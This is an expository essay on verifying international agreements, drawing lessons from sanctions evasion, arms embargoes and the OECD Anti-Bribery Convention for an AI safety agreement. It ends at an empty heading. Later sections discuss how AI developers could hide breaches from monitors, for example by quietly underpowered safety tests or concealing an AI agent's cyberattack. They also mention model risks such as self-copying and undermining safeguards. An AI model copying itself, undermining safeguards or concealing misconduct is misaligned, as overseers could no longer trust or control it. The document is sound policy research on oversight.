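If Russia buys more pumps from China, Chinese factories may have replaced German ones as suppliers, or Chinese traders may be reselling German pumps. In *Trade Sanctions*, Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025) could often tell which, because they had Russian customs records of individual transactions. Each record lists the product, its value and weight, the sending and buying firms, the country that shipped the goods and the country that produced them.

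Egorov and colleagues combined these records with a list of the products that each of 35 countries had banned. The bans covered 36% of Russia's pre-war imports by value. Their unit of analysis is a product from a particular country, such as German pumps. To estimate the effect of banning German pumps, one can compare them with pumps from countries that did not ban pumps, which accounts for changes in Russia's demand for pumps. One can also compare them with German products that Germany did not ban, which accounts for a general decline in trade with Germany. The study made both comparisons at once for all products.

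Direct imports of the banned varieties fell by 55% relative to the others. (The estimated effect was −0.802 on a logarithmic scale, and e^−0.802 is about 0.45.) By the end of 2023 the fall had reached 72%. Before the invasion, imports of the two groups had followed similar trends, which makes it more likely that the bans caused the difference.

Meanwhile, imports of the same products from countries friendly to Russia, such as China and Turkey, rose by 138%. Nearly all of the increase came from goods made outside the country that shipped them, and about two-thirds came from goods made in the countries that had imposed sanctions. The true share of goods from sanctioning countries was probably larger, because importers have a reason to falsely declare the origin of Western goods.

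Egorov and colleagues added up all the routes and found that total imports of sanctioned products fell by 27% relative to other products. Rerouting and new suppliers had therefore made up for about half of the loss. Counting only direct trade would have made the sanctions look about twice as effective as they were, while someone who saw only the growth in rerouting might have concluded that they had failed.

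Chupilkin and colleagues estimate that extra exports through Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan replaced less than 10% of the lost direct trade. Those three economies are small, and Egorov and colleagues also counted goods arriving through places such as Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates, so the two findings are compatible. Russian customs records are also incomplete for trade inside the customs union, where mirror statistics are most useful.

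A third study is harder to reconcile with the customs records. Ito (2026), in *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia*, uses trade statistics up to 2024 and concludes that Russia mostly found other suppliers, with only limited re-export of European goods. Ito tested whether countries that imported more of a restricted product from the EU also exported more of it to Russia. They did, but a 1% increase in imports was associated with only about a 0.02% to 0.03% increase in exports. Ito acknowledges that these statistics can't fully separate re-exports from local products. The customs records are better evidence on this point because they list the origin of the goods. However, they also cover goods from outside the EU, such as American and Taiwanese ones, which Ito did not study.

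Scheckenhofer, Teti and Wanner, in *Escaping Protectionism*, use a model of world trade to distinguish lawful diversion to new suppliers from illicit re-exporting. They use Russian customs records to identify goods that came from a sanctioning country through an intermediary. They then compare actual enforcement with two hypothetical cases, one in which enforcement is perfect and nobody re-exports, but Russian buyers can still turn to lawful suppliers, and one in which nothing restrains evasion.

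Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, that the model predicts Russia would import 40 units of a product under perfect enforcement and 90 under unconstrained evasion, and Russia actually imports 60. Evasion has added 20 units, and enforcement has prevented another 30. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions about how easily buyers can switch suppliers, since nobody observes either scenario.

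Under an AI agreement, investigators would also need to distinguish leakage from defection by companies that had moved their work abroad. Total development outside the agreement could look the same in both cases, so they would need to know where the chips, staff and money came from.

### Share prices and arms embargoes

Investors may know about illegal business that never appears in trade statistics. *Detecting Illegal Arms Trade* (DellaVigna and La Ferrara, 2009) used share prices to look for breaches of United Nations arms embargoes on eight countries, including Angola, Liberia, Sudan and the former Yugoslavia, between 1990 and 2005.

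The test relies on a difference in what companies gain from a war. If fighting worsens during an embargo, a company that obeys the embargo can't sell more weapons and will probably wait longer to trade legally again. Its shares should fall slightly or stay the same. A company that secretly supplies the war gains customers, so its shares should rise if investors know about the sales.

DellaVigna and La Ferrara chose 18 sudden events during embargoes, eight that worsened a conflict and ten that eased one. They counted news stories to check that each event was important and unexpected, because share prices would already reflect an event that investors expected. They then calculated abnormal returns for 153 arms makers over the three days around each event. An abnormal return is the change in a company's share price beyond what the movement of the whole market would predict.

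There was no significant effect across all the companies together, but there was a clear difference when they were divided by how corrupt their home countries were. When a war worsened, shares in companies from less corrupt countries fell by 0.42 percentage points, while shares in companies from more corrupt countries rose by 0.73 points. About 72% of the observations came from less corrupt countries, so the weighted average is only about −0.1 points, and an average that close to zero can hide a group of companies that are breaking the rules.

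Home countries are responsible for monitoring their arms makers, so a breach should have milder consequences for a company where officials are more corrupt. That was a reason to divide the sample this way, though dividing a sample after finding nothing can produce patterns by chance. Companies from countries that published little about their arms exports, or from countries outside the OECD, showed a similar pattern. Results were weaker for measures of press freedom and bribe-paying, and not significant for shareholder protection.

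Other checks support the finding. Shares in companies from more corrupt countries moved in the predicted direction in 13 of the 18 events, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. When DellaVigna and La Ferrara repeated the analysis for 396 other dates before and after the events, only one produced a gap between the groups as large as the real one. They found no difference between the groups when wars worsened outside an embargo, as one would expect if the gap came from illegal sales rather than from the kinds of weapons each group made.

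This is the closest thing to statistical evidence that lax home governments make their companies more likely to cheat, but it is indirect. Investors may have believed rumours of illegal sales that never took place, and corruption is a rough measure of how willing a government is to enforce an embargo.

### From a pattern to a company

DellaVigna and La Ferrara also tried to identify individual violators by looking for companies whose shares reacted suspiciously at least twice in the same conflict. They found 23 such cases at 19 companies. Fourteen of the cases involved companies from less corrupt countries, which make up most of the sample. They did not name the companies, because there were too few events to rule out coincidence.

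Many of the suspicious reactions in the study may have been coincidences. The study has about 1,790 observations, each of one company's shares around one event. If each test has a 5% chance of producing a suspicious reaction by accident, there would be about 89 even if every company were honest. The paper's counts imply 151. By this rough estimate, more than half of the suspicious reactions were accidental, and there is no way to tell from the share prices which ones. DellaVigna and La Ferrara suggest using the results to choose companies to investigate, which is reasonable, but it would not be reasonable to punish a company on this evidence.

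Records that name companies can also mislead. The Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet found ball bearings marked "SKF", the name of a Swedish manufacturer, in Russian drones shot down in Ukraine. FREE Network's *Torbjörn Becker on Sanctions Evasion Through Third Countries* (2025) reports that up to half a billion kronor's worth of SKF-labelled products may have entered Russia by indirect routes, according to Russian customs data and an analysis by Corisk. SKF says the bearings in the drones are counterfeit. Even if they are genuine, a distributor could have resold them without the company's knowledge.

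The same uncertainty affects the missing exports to Central Asia. A European manufacturer may have suspected nothing, or may have noticed that a small Kyrgyz customer was suddenly ordering enough engine parts for a large country and decided not to ask why. The trade statistics would be the same in either case. An investigator would need emails, contracts or a witness to tell which happened.

A partner government can show the home government the gap and ask for an explanation, even without knowing which company was responsible. If the home government still doesn't investigate, it is tolerating whatever caused the gap. The partner also doesn't have to accuse anyone in particular, which may make it easier for an ally to ask.

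### Which AI records could be compared

Mirror statistics work because two parties record the same event and at least one of them has no reason to falsify its record. Some breaches of an AI agreement, especially those involving large amounts of hardware, would leave similar pairs of records. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) propose using customs data, energy use and financial transactions to find data centres or training runs that break an agreement. They note that economists have used energy consumption to question China's reported economic growth.

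| Records to compare | Breach that a gap might reveal | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold and chips declared | An undeclared data centre | Chips in storage, broken or resold |
| Electricity supplied and computing declared | A larger training run than reported | Cooling, or other work on the site |
| Cloud bills and computing declared | A training run on rented machines | Computing for customers, or unused bookings |

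Suppose a manufacturer records selling 100,000 chips to a company that declares only 80,000. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, the declared chips would use 120 megawatts. If the electricity company is supplying 150 megawatts, the extra 30 megawatts would be enough to run the 20,000 undeclared chips. Either gap might have an innocent explanation, but two gaps that both correspond to 20,000 chips would be hard to dismiss, particularly if the manufacturer and the electricity company kept their records separately.

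Electricity figures are only a rough guide. Wasil and colleagues think coarse measurements might reveal only large violations, and that a company could hide its energy use by building next to a power plant. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that measuring a whole data centre's electricity use is ineffective if the building also houses power-hungry work unrelated to AI. More precise methods would require equipment inside the data centre.

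Financial records are easier to obtain from friendly governments than from rivals, but shell companies can disguise a buyer. A cloud provider that shares an interest with a developer, for example because it owns part of it, could also agree with the developer on a false figure. Other suppliers might be more independent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so their suppliers' documents could help reveal hidden sites. To hide a site, a company would have to persuade all of these suppliers to keep quiet, or buy from each through a front.

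There are perhaps a dozen frontier developers, too few for researchers to average out chance events as they can with thousands of products or 153 arms makers. But if 20,000 chips were missing from a country's national figures and only three companies there could use that many, investigators would have very few suspects.

Share prices would probably reveal much less. In the arms study, small companies' share prices reacted most strongly, and a typical company's estimated profit from breaking an embargo was only about $1 million to $3 million a year. Skipping a safety test would probably change a very large developer's value too little for researchers to notice, even if investors knew about it. Few outside events would affect only the developers that had cheated, in the way that a worsening war affects only the arms makers supplying it.

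The breaches that matter most to a safety agreement may leave no mismatch. If safety tests account for 2% of the computing a company uses on a model, skipping half of them changes the total by 1%, which is much less than the likely error in an estimate based on electricity use. A company could also run every test with too little effort to reveal a dangerous ability, while using almost as much electricity as honest testing would. Or it could privately decide that a new model is only an update, without changing any outside record.

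Some hidden breaches would involve an outsider with separate records. If a company claims that a contractor spent six weeks testing a model, the contractor's invoices might show two. If it conceals a cyberattack by one of its AI agents, the victim may have logs of the attack. An agreement could create more records to compare by requiring outside testers to tell partner governments directly how many hours they worked and which version they tested. If a company did all its testing in-house, there would be no outside records to check its claims against.

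## Surveys and case counts from the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention

Trade records and share prices can reveal hidden conduct, but they seldom show whether a treaty made companies behave better. Researchers can test this for the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention because its members came under stricter review at different times and many countries never joined. They have done so by surveying companies in Vietnam and counting bribery cases around the world.

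### Why this treaty is a close test

In 1977 the United States made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials. The companies complained that they were losing business to competitors that could still bribe, and a 1988 amendment required the president to negotiate similar rules with other OECD countries. Governments adopted the Convention in 1997. The OECD's *Working Group on Bribery* lists 46 parties: all 38 OECD countries and eight others. Most are on friendly terms. The main exception is Russia, which the OECD suspended from most of the group's work in 2022.

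Each government promises to punish its own companies for bribes that may have won them foreign contracts, so it has the motives to look away described in the model of home governments. To counter these motives, Article 5 of the treaty, as given in Likumi.lv's *Convention on Combating Bribery*, says that investigations and prosecutions must not be influenced by "considerations of national economic interest" or the effect on relations with another state.

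Members check on one another through peer review, which is carried out in phases. In Phase 1, reviewers checked whether each country's laws met the treaty's standard. In Phase 2, from 2002, they looked at whether the country was applying those laws, although they still concentrated on the legal texts. Neither phase posed much of a threat to a company paying bribes abroad. In December 2009 the Working Group announced a timetable for Phase 3, which ran from 2010 to 2015. In that phase, reviewers examined how each government had handled particular cases, and their reports could describe a company's conduct in detail. Phase 4 is under way.

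A country can't veto the report on itself, and the reports can be blunt. In Australia's Phase 3 review, the Working Group complained that 28 referrals to the federal police had led to only one case with prosecutions. But the group can do little beyond embarrassing a government, for example by issuing a press release or sending a high-level mission. *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements* (Jensen and Malesky, 2017) quotes Drago Kos, then the group's chair, as saying of its members that "we cannot literally force them to do anything".

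Enforcement increased but has remained very uneven. Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2026), in *Unpacking Compliance and “Leakages” in International Regimes*, count 641 bribery cases that members enforced in 2010–2014, up from 259 in the previous five years. According to the OECD's *5 key data insights on how the worlds largest economies are combatting* (2026), members had convicted or sanctioned at least 752 individuals and 315 companies in criminal proceedings by the end of 2024, but sixteen of the 46 had never reported a sanction of any kind for foreign bribery. Belgium had convicted five individuals and no companies since its 2013 review, according to Belga News Agency's *OECD: Belgium must strengthen fight against foreign bribery*. Convictions partly reflect how hard each government looks for bribery, so researchers need a measure that doesn't depend on the home government.

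### Asking companies without exposing them

Jensen and Malesky used an annual survey of foreign companies in Vietnam. About 59% of the investors came from countries in the Convention, mainly South Korea and Japan, and most of the rest came from Taiwan, China and Singapore. The two groups were similar in size and worked under the same Vietnamese officials.

Asking companies directly whether they had paid bribes would have given misleading results. After Phase 3 began, the share of companies from member countries that refused to answer a direct question about unofficial payments rose from about 26% to 33%. If the companies that refused to answer were mostly those that paid bribes, recorded bribery would have fallen even if actual bribery had not.

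The survey therefore also used the unmatched count technique. Half of the companies, chosen at random, received a list of three ordinary ways to speed up registration, such as using a government website or hiring a local law firm. The other half received the same list plus a fourth item, paying an informal charge. Each company reported only how many of the things on its list it had done, so none had to admit directly to paying the charge.

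Suppose 100 companies receive each list. Those with the short list report 160 activities, and those with the long list report 185. Because the lists are assigned at random, the ordinary activities should be about equally common in both groups. The extra 25 must be informal charges, so about 25% of companies paid them. A company that answers "two" does not reveal whether it paid, because it may have used the website and hired a lawyer. Only an answer of "four" would reveal a payment, and few companies came near that.

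In the real survey, companies with the short list averaged 1.629 activities and those with the long list averaged 1.882, so about 25.3% had paid a bribe to register. The technique protects respondents but makes the estimate less precise. Even with thousands of companies, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way.

Jensen and Malesky then compared companies that had registered before 2010 with those that registered later. Among companies from member countries, the share that had paid fell from about 30% to 22%. Among the others, it rose from 21% to nearly 27%. The share therefore fell by about 14 percentage points in member-country companies relative to the others, a comparison known as a difference-in-differences estimate. After adjusting for companies' industry, size and other characteristics, the researchers estimated a relative fall of 19.3 points, with a 95% range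 of roughly 5 to 34.

In the adjusted figures, most of the 19.3 points came from a 14.4-point rise in bribery by companies from outside the Convention, while bribery by members' companies fell by only about 5 points. Jensen and Malesky think that bribery was increasing throughout Vietnam after the country joined the World Trade Organization, and that members' companies would have followed the trend without the treaty.

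They also divided the member countries by whether the home government had investigated or punished any foreign bribery in the previous year.

| Company's home country | Change in bribery after 2010 | Change relative to non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the Convention | +14.4 points | n/a |
| Member with no recent enforcement | +0.5 points | −13.9 points |
| Member with some recent enforcement | −8.1 points | −22.5 points |

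(The middle column follows from adding the paper's estimates together. The paper's conclusion describes the 22.5 points as a fall from the earlier period, but the regression measures it against non-members.)

Jensen and Malesky conclude that concern for reputation kept companies from bribing more, even where their governments did nothing, but that only enforcement at home made them bribe less. The pattern is plausible, but the evidence is fairly weak. The estimate of −13.9 points is not statistically significant, and the gap between the two kinds of member is smaller than the margin of error on either. A narrower comparison gives better evidence that reputation matters. Japan and South Korea hardly enforced the Convention, yet bribery by their companies fell by about 21 points relative to companies from Taiwan and Singapore. All four economies are wealthy and export heavily, and Taiwan is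 outside the treaty because its dispute with China keeps it out of most international organisations, not because of its position on bribery.

The survey can't show that any particular company changed its behaviour, because a company normally registers only once. Member-country companies that relied on bribes may instead have stopped coming to Vietnam. Only about a quarter of the foreign companies approached took part, and some had to remember a registration from years earlier. In a separate question about kickbacks on government contracts, 19.3% of bidders said they had paid them, but the question covered only the past year, so the answers can't be used to compare behaviour before and after 2010.

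A more serious gap is that the survey can miss bribes paid through intermediaries. Hiring a local firm appears on both lists as an ordinary activity, so it cancels out even if the local firm passes part of its fee to an official. *“Leakage” in International Regulatory Regimes* (Chapman, Jensen and colleagues, 2021) finds evidence of this indirect bribery in Vietnam, and its theory predicts that the Convention would encourage it. Some of the fall that Jensen and Malesky measured may therefore have been a switch to indirect bribes. That would be firm-level defection, because the Convention forbids indirect bribes too.

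### Counting only what foreigners discovered

Crippa and colleagues tested the Convention worldwide, using documented cases of alleged bribery between 2000 and 2019. They left out every case that first came to light in the company's home country.

For example, suppose a country's companies pay 100 bribes a year, of which the home government discovers 5% and foreign authorities discover 4%. After a harsh review, the companies pay 60 bribes a year, but the home government now discovers 15% of them. Its count rises from 5 to 9, even though bribery has fallen by 40%. Foreign authorities still discover 4%, so their count falls from 4 to 2.4, which correctly reflects the 40% drop.

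The correction isn't perfect. A home government that investigates more will discover some cases before foreign authorities would have, and those cases drop out of the foreign count. If the home government in the example always discovered such cases first, the foreign count would fall by 46% instead of 40%. Foreign authorities may also have become more active over the period. Crippa and colleagues checked this by leaving out cases that emerged in the country where the bribe was paid, and then cases that the United States pursued against other countries' companies. The result held both times.

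Of the 1,445 cases in the paper's main summary, 787 first came to light in the company's home country, 307 in the bribed official's country, 231 in the United States as a third country and 120 in other third countries. Foreign authorities were therefore first in 658 known cases, or 46%, although the paper's text gives the number discovered abroad as over a thousand. Governments sometimes act together against the same scheme. Anticor.world (2026) reports that the OECD studied 31 such cases between December 2008 and March 2026, beginning with action by Germany and the United States against Siemens.

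Crippa and colleagues compared countries that had entered Phase 3 with countries that had not, including those outside the Convention. The gap between the two groups showed no clear trend before entry and began to change about two years after it. Six years after entry, the number of cases had fallen by about one per country per year relative to the other group. This is a relative fall of 135% from the pre-entry average of 0.74 cases, and it can exceed 100% because it combines a fall in one group with a rise in the other. Entering Phase 2 had no visible effect, which suggests that companies responded to scrutiny of enforcement rather than of legal wording.

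This measure alone can't distinguish a fall in bribery by members' companies from a rise in bribery by their competitors. The gap changes by 10 if members' companies pay 10 fewer bribes and nothing else changes. It also changes by 10 if they pay 5 fewer and their competitors pay 5 more, which leaves total bribery unchanged.

To separate them, Crippa and colleagues used the fact that a company can take over a rival's bribes only where the two compete. They measured competition by how similar two countries' exports were and how much the rival country sold to a given market. In the Philippines, for example, Italian exporters face stronger competition from China than from Germany, because China sells more there. The researchers then sorted pairs of home and host countries into three equal groups. Percentages are relative to the average number of cases for a pair not under Phase 3.

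| Competition with companies not under Phase 3 | Total effect on the gap | Fall among companies under Phase 3 | Rise among their competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −100% | −100% | 0% |
| Medium | −143% | −100% | +43% |
| High | −286% | −100% | +186% |

Where competition was strongest, bribery by competitors rose nearly twice as much as it fell among companies under stricter enforcement. If that is right, the Convention increased bribery in those markets.

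Crippa and colleagues estimated only the total effect from the data. They assumed that companies under Phase 3 cut their bribery by the same amount everywhere, and attributed the rest to competitors. The figure of 186% is too high if these companies had more bribes to cut in competitive markets, and too low if competition made them more reluctant to stop. The baseline is also uncertain, because the researchers found no significant effect in the less competitive half of countries when they instead divided them at the median level of competition. Without a fall there, the subtraction can't show how much members' companies changed their own behaviour. The measure of competition also covers only trade in goods, while some of the largest bribes concern construction.

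The increase among competitors is more believable because companies in Vietnam also reported one. But the studies are not fully independent, because Edmund Malesky is an author of all three and two rely on the Vietnamese survey.

### Why competitors might bribe more

Chapman and colleagues explain leakage to companies outside the treaty with a model in which each company can stay out of a foreign market, enter honestly, or pay a bribe that guarantees access. Each company's profit shrinks as more companies enter. A treaty makes bribery riskier for some companies, and when those companies stay out, the market becomes more profitable for the rest. A bribe that wasn't worth paying before may then be worthwhile.

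Suppose a market yields 120 in profit, shared equally by the companies that enter, and each must pay a bribe of 25 to get in. These numbers are invented. Four companies enter and receive 30 each. A fifth stays out because each share would fall to 24. Two of the four are from treaty countries and two are from outside, where one more company could do the work. The treaty then adds an expected penalty of 15 for companies from member countries, so entry now costs them 40 and they leave. The third outside company enters, and each of the three receives 40. The number of bribes falls from four to three, but outside companies now pay all three, up from two. If a fourth outside company had been able to do the work, it would have entered too, and the treaty would have prevented no bribes.

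The Duke Center for International Development's *Did the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention Increase Bribery?* says that in Vietnam, bribery rose enough among companies from non-member countries to offset the fall among companies from member countries. That depends on which figures one uses. If companies from member countries made up 59% of foreign investors throughout, the unadjusted percentages imply that bribery by foreign companies as a whole fell by about 2 percentage points, while the adjusted ones imply that it rose by about 3.

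Leakage also affects how to interpret Jensen and Malesky's result. If bribery in Vietnam was rising for other reasons, the treaty left bribery among members' companies 19.3 points lower than it would otherwise have been. If the treaty caused the increase among outsiders, its direct benefit was only the fall of about 5 points, and the increase of 14.4 points has to be weighed against that benefit. The truth is probably somewhere in between, but the survey can't show where.

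In separate work on foreign investment, Crippa finds that shared rules do not necessarily harm the companies they bind. Lost business is therefore only part of what determines how tempted a company is to cheat.

### From bribes to safety tests

Crippa and colleagues' method works because foreign authorities can discover a bribe without the home government's help, either from the recipient or from a trail of payments and false accounts. A skipped in-house safety test may involve no recipient and leave no such trail. There would then be almost no foreign discoveries to count, and their absence would be little evidence that AI companies were complying.

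The unmatched count technique is easier to transfer. Researchers could give staff at AI companies a list of events and ask how many happened on their last project, with "we reported a test as complete when it was not" included on half of the lists. But there are too few frontier developers for a survey of companies, and few people run these tests. If answers varied as much as they did in Vietnam, two groups of 200 staff would give a margin of error of about ±20 percentage points. The survey could detect widespread false reporting but not an occasional breach, and it would not identify the company responsible.

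In AI, leakage would mean that developers outside the agreement did more of the risky work because those inside had slowed down. Suppose an agreement requires three months of testing before each release. A developer outside it that is two months behind can now release first and win customers who would have gone to a more careful company. Investors who expect this may give it more money and computing power. Models of AI races suggest that it might also skip more tests because it now has a chance of catching the leaders. But a developer that had been cutting corners to keep up might cut fewer if the leaders slowed down. The bribery model has no equivalent of this, so the estimate of 186% can't be applied to AI.

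Leakage is limited by how many outsiders can do the work. In the foreign market example, the treaty still prevented one bribe because only three outside companies could do the work. Far fewer companies can train a frontier model than can pay a bribe, so an AI agreement that covered nearly every capable developer would have little leakage at first, and more as others caught up. Barring untested outside models from the members' markets would not protect other countries or stop an outside developer from training a dangerous model and using it internally.

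A company inside the agreement could exploit the difference by buying risky work from a developer outside it, much as some companies in Vietnam seem to have bribed through local firms. Partner governments might mistake this for leakage unless they knew who had paid for the work. Chapman and colleagues' theory implies that stricter enforcement makes such arrangements more attractive, so rules about a company's tests would need to cover its contractors too.

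Leakage also gives companies an argument for weaker enforcement at home. When American companies complained in the 1980s about competitors who could bribe freely, the US government tried to bring those competitors under the same rules. In 2025 it relaxed its own enforcement instead. On 5 February that year, the attorney general told prosecutors to focus on bribery involving transnational criminal organisations, and *FCPA Year-in-Review* (2026) describes an almost immediate pause in enforcement of the 1977 law. Crippa and colleagues attribute the pause to concern about American companies' competitiveness, a motive that is hard to reconcile with Article 5. The United States, home to most leading AI developers, could face the same complaint about rivals outside a safety agreement, and it could again respond by seeking more members or by enforcing less.

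## The record of AI companies under safety commitments

Bribery and export controls are only analogies for AI safety, but AI companies have themselves made safety promises to governments since 2023. Researchers, campaigners and a few public authorities have tried to check whether the companies keep those promises. Most of this checking relies on documents that the companies chose to publish, so it works well for promises to publish something but much less well for promises about what staff do inside the company.

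### The Seoul deadline

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. In September 2024 only four companies had one, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twenty signatories, including four that joined after Seoul, and twelve published policies. These came from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. At the time of the Paris summit, xAI had only a draft, which it replaced with a final version in August 2025.

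*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six signatories that had still published nothing: 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI in China, Inflection AI in the United States, Mistral AI in France, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. IBM and Samsung, which also signed, are on neither list.

Anyone could see that the frameworks did not exist, so missing this deadline wasn't firm-level defection. It was about the easiest kind of breach for a government to deal with, but the Seoul text gave governments no way to respond. France hosted the summit that served as the deadline, and one of the companies that missed it was French. The five developers that Stelling and colleagues class as the most advanced (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta) all published something, so the frameworks cover a larger share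 of the dangerous work than the count of twelve companies out of twenty suggests.

### Scoring companies on what they disclose

In July 2023, seven companies had already made a broader set of eight voluntary commitments to the White House, ranging from outside testing to protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to run a company's model. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies on these commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

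The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own words. The promise to prioritize research on social risks, for example, became four questions, one of which was whether the company advances AI safety research. A company scored 1 on a question if the researchers found one of its own documents showing that it had done what the question described, and 0 if they did not. They made 480 judgements from documents available by the end of 2024. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, partly so that each company would control its own score.

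The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had been a signatory for only five months. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, had the six highest scores. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

A company that scored 0 may still have protected its weights. The companies had promised public reports under only one of the eight commitments, so they broke no promise by staying silent on the others, and a security team has good reasons not to describe its defences. Some of the sixteen barely develop models of their own and have few weights to protect. A score of 1 is also weak evidence of how well a company protects its weights. A company that strictly limits who can copy its weights but never mentions it would score 0, while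 one that publishes a blog post about strict limits but lets hundreds of engineers ignore them would score 1.

Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, because nobody set up a way to monitor them. They recommend that companies report within about six months what they did for each promise, and whether they would have done it anyway. The second part matters because, as Downs and colleagues argue, high compliance often means that the treaty required little. A company can earn most of the 30 points by continuing to do what it was already doing.

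Companies could also read the wording in their own favor. The July 2023 text covered models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". If "current" means July 2023, nearly every frontier model since then is covered, but if it means the day of release, a company that always stayed slightly behind the leader would never have to keep the promises. The September version applied to models more powerful than the company's own best one. This closed the gap but gave the later signatories different duties.

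### Grading the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, who work for the nonprofit SaferAI, graded the texts of the twelve published frameworks. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than "we may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others reviewed the scores.

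Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, and Cohere, in last place, 8%. The median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding. It includes practices that airlines and nuclear operators had decades to develop, and Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational. It is more useful to compare the scores with what AI companies have already shown to be possible. A company that copied the best provision from any of the twelve companies on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

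The study found that few of the promises are definite enough for anyone to detect a breach. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Anthropic promised outside reviews about once a year, but these would check whether staff had followed the procedure, not whether the safeguards worked. G42, an Emirati company, promised annual external audits and came third overall with 24%. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which the study discloses.

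A company's score for its written commitments doesn't directly measure its conduct. xAI scored 75% for its promises to disclose risk information, yet it released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a summary of a model's tests and limits), despite a commitment to share evaluation results. Other companies have strong internal practices but score poorly because they write little down. Rankings can even reverse depending on whether words or behaviour are graded. Meta came slightly ahead of Google DeepMind in this study, by 21% to 20%, but AI Lab Watch, which also looked at other evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

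On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the leading five scored best. Smaller developers may have thought harder about those points. But an ambitious promise is also easy to make if the company's models are unlikely to come near the threshold that would trigger it, so the strongest written commitments could come from companies that will never have to act on them.

### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

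In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter from the campaign group PauseAI accusing Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments. Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March, labelled "experimental", but did not publish a model card until about three weeks later. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that Britain's AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked the model.

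Both sides agreed on the dates but disagreed about what the promise required, and the Seoul text sets no deadline for publishing a particular model's test results. Waiting three weeks to publish looks like a breach of the spirit of the commitment if an "experimental" version open to the public counts as a release, but otherwise Google published in good time. The letter also came from legislators in a partner country, who could embarrass Google but could not obtain a ruling.

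### SB 53 and OpenAI's missing risk tiers

California's SB 53 turns some AI safety commitments into legal duties. Since January 2026, it has required frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit severe risks, including risks from models they use only internally, and to follow it. Each company decides most of what its framework contains.

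In September 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53, California's AI safety law, at least three times (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). In May OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework, the document that the law requires. In it, the company commits to placing every new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The documents accompanying these models don't give a tier for any of the four dangers.

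OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies. It describes an older document, its Preparedness Framework, as the foundation of its safety work, and the newer one as an explanation of how that work meets regulatory requirements. It published assessments of the models under the older framework and rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk, that framework's highest level. A company trying to hide its model's dangers would be unlikely to publish that rating, so for cyberattacks this looks more like a paperwork failure than concealment.

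The case is harder to dismiss for loss of control. The Midas Project says that the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of this danger, so nothing OpenAI published could replace the missing tier. But Stelling and colleagues credited OpenAI with dividing autonomy risks into smaller categories, such as a model's ability to copy itself or undermine safeguards, which may overlap with loss of control. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's staff assigned tiers privately, considered the older assessment equivalent, or never did the work. An inspector could probably find out in an afternoon by asking for the tiers and the dates staff assigned them.

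The Midas Project could bring this accusation only because OpenAI had made a definite promise. If OpenAI had written that it "may consider assigning risk tiers where appropriate", there would have been nothing to report. SB 53 therefore gives a cautious legal department a reason to make the next framework vaguer. European law discourages this, at least on paper. A company can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria.

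Companies may also keep two documents, one to comply with the law and another for the public. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 in addition to its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling and colleagues graded the scaling policy because it was the more comprehensive of the two. A partner government that read only the scaling policy could overestimate how much of it a court would enforce.

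The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can sue for it. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law treats as large. It isn't clear what would count as one violation. If each of OpenAI's three releases counted as one, the company could owe at most $3 million. If each missing tier counted, there would be twelve violations and a maximum penalty of $12 million, which is about two hours' revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

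By the deterrence rule, a fine can't prevent a breach that is worth more than the fine, however good the inspectors are. Suppose that skipping an assessment lets a company release a model a week earlier, and that the extra week is worth $15 million. The gain is fifteen times the penalty, so the company would profit even if it were certain to be caught. A court ruling that it broke a safety law could also lose it government contracts and help others to sue. But nobody has yet measured those losses for an AI company, and under SB 53 they would have to provide nearly all the deterrence.

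### Promises changed in the open

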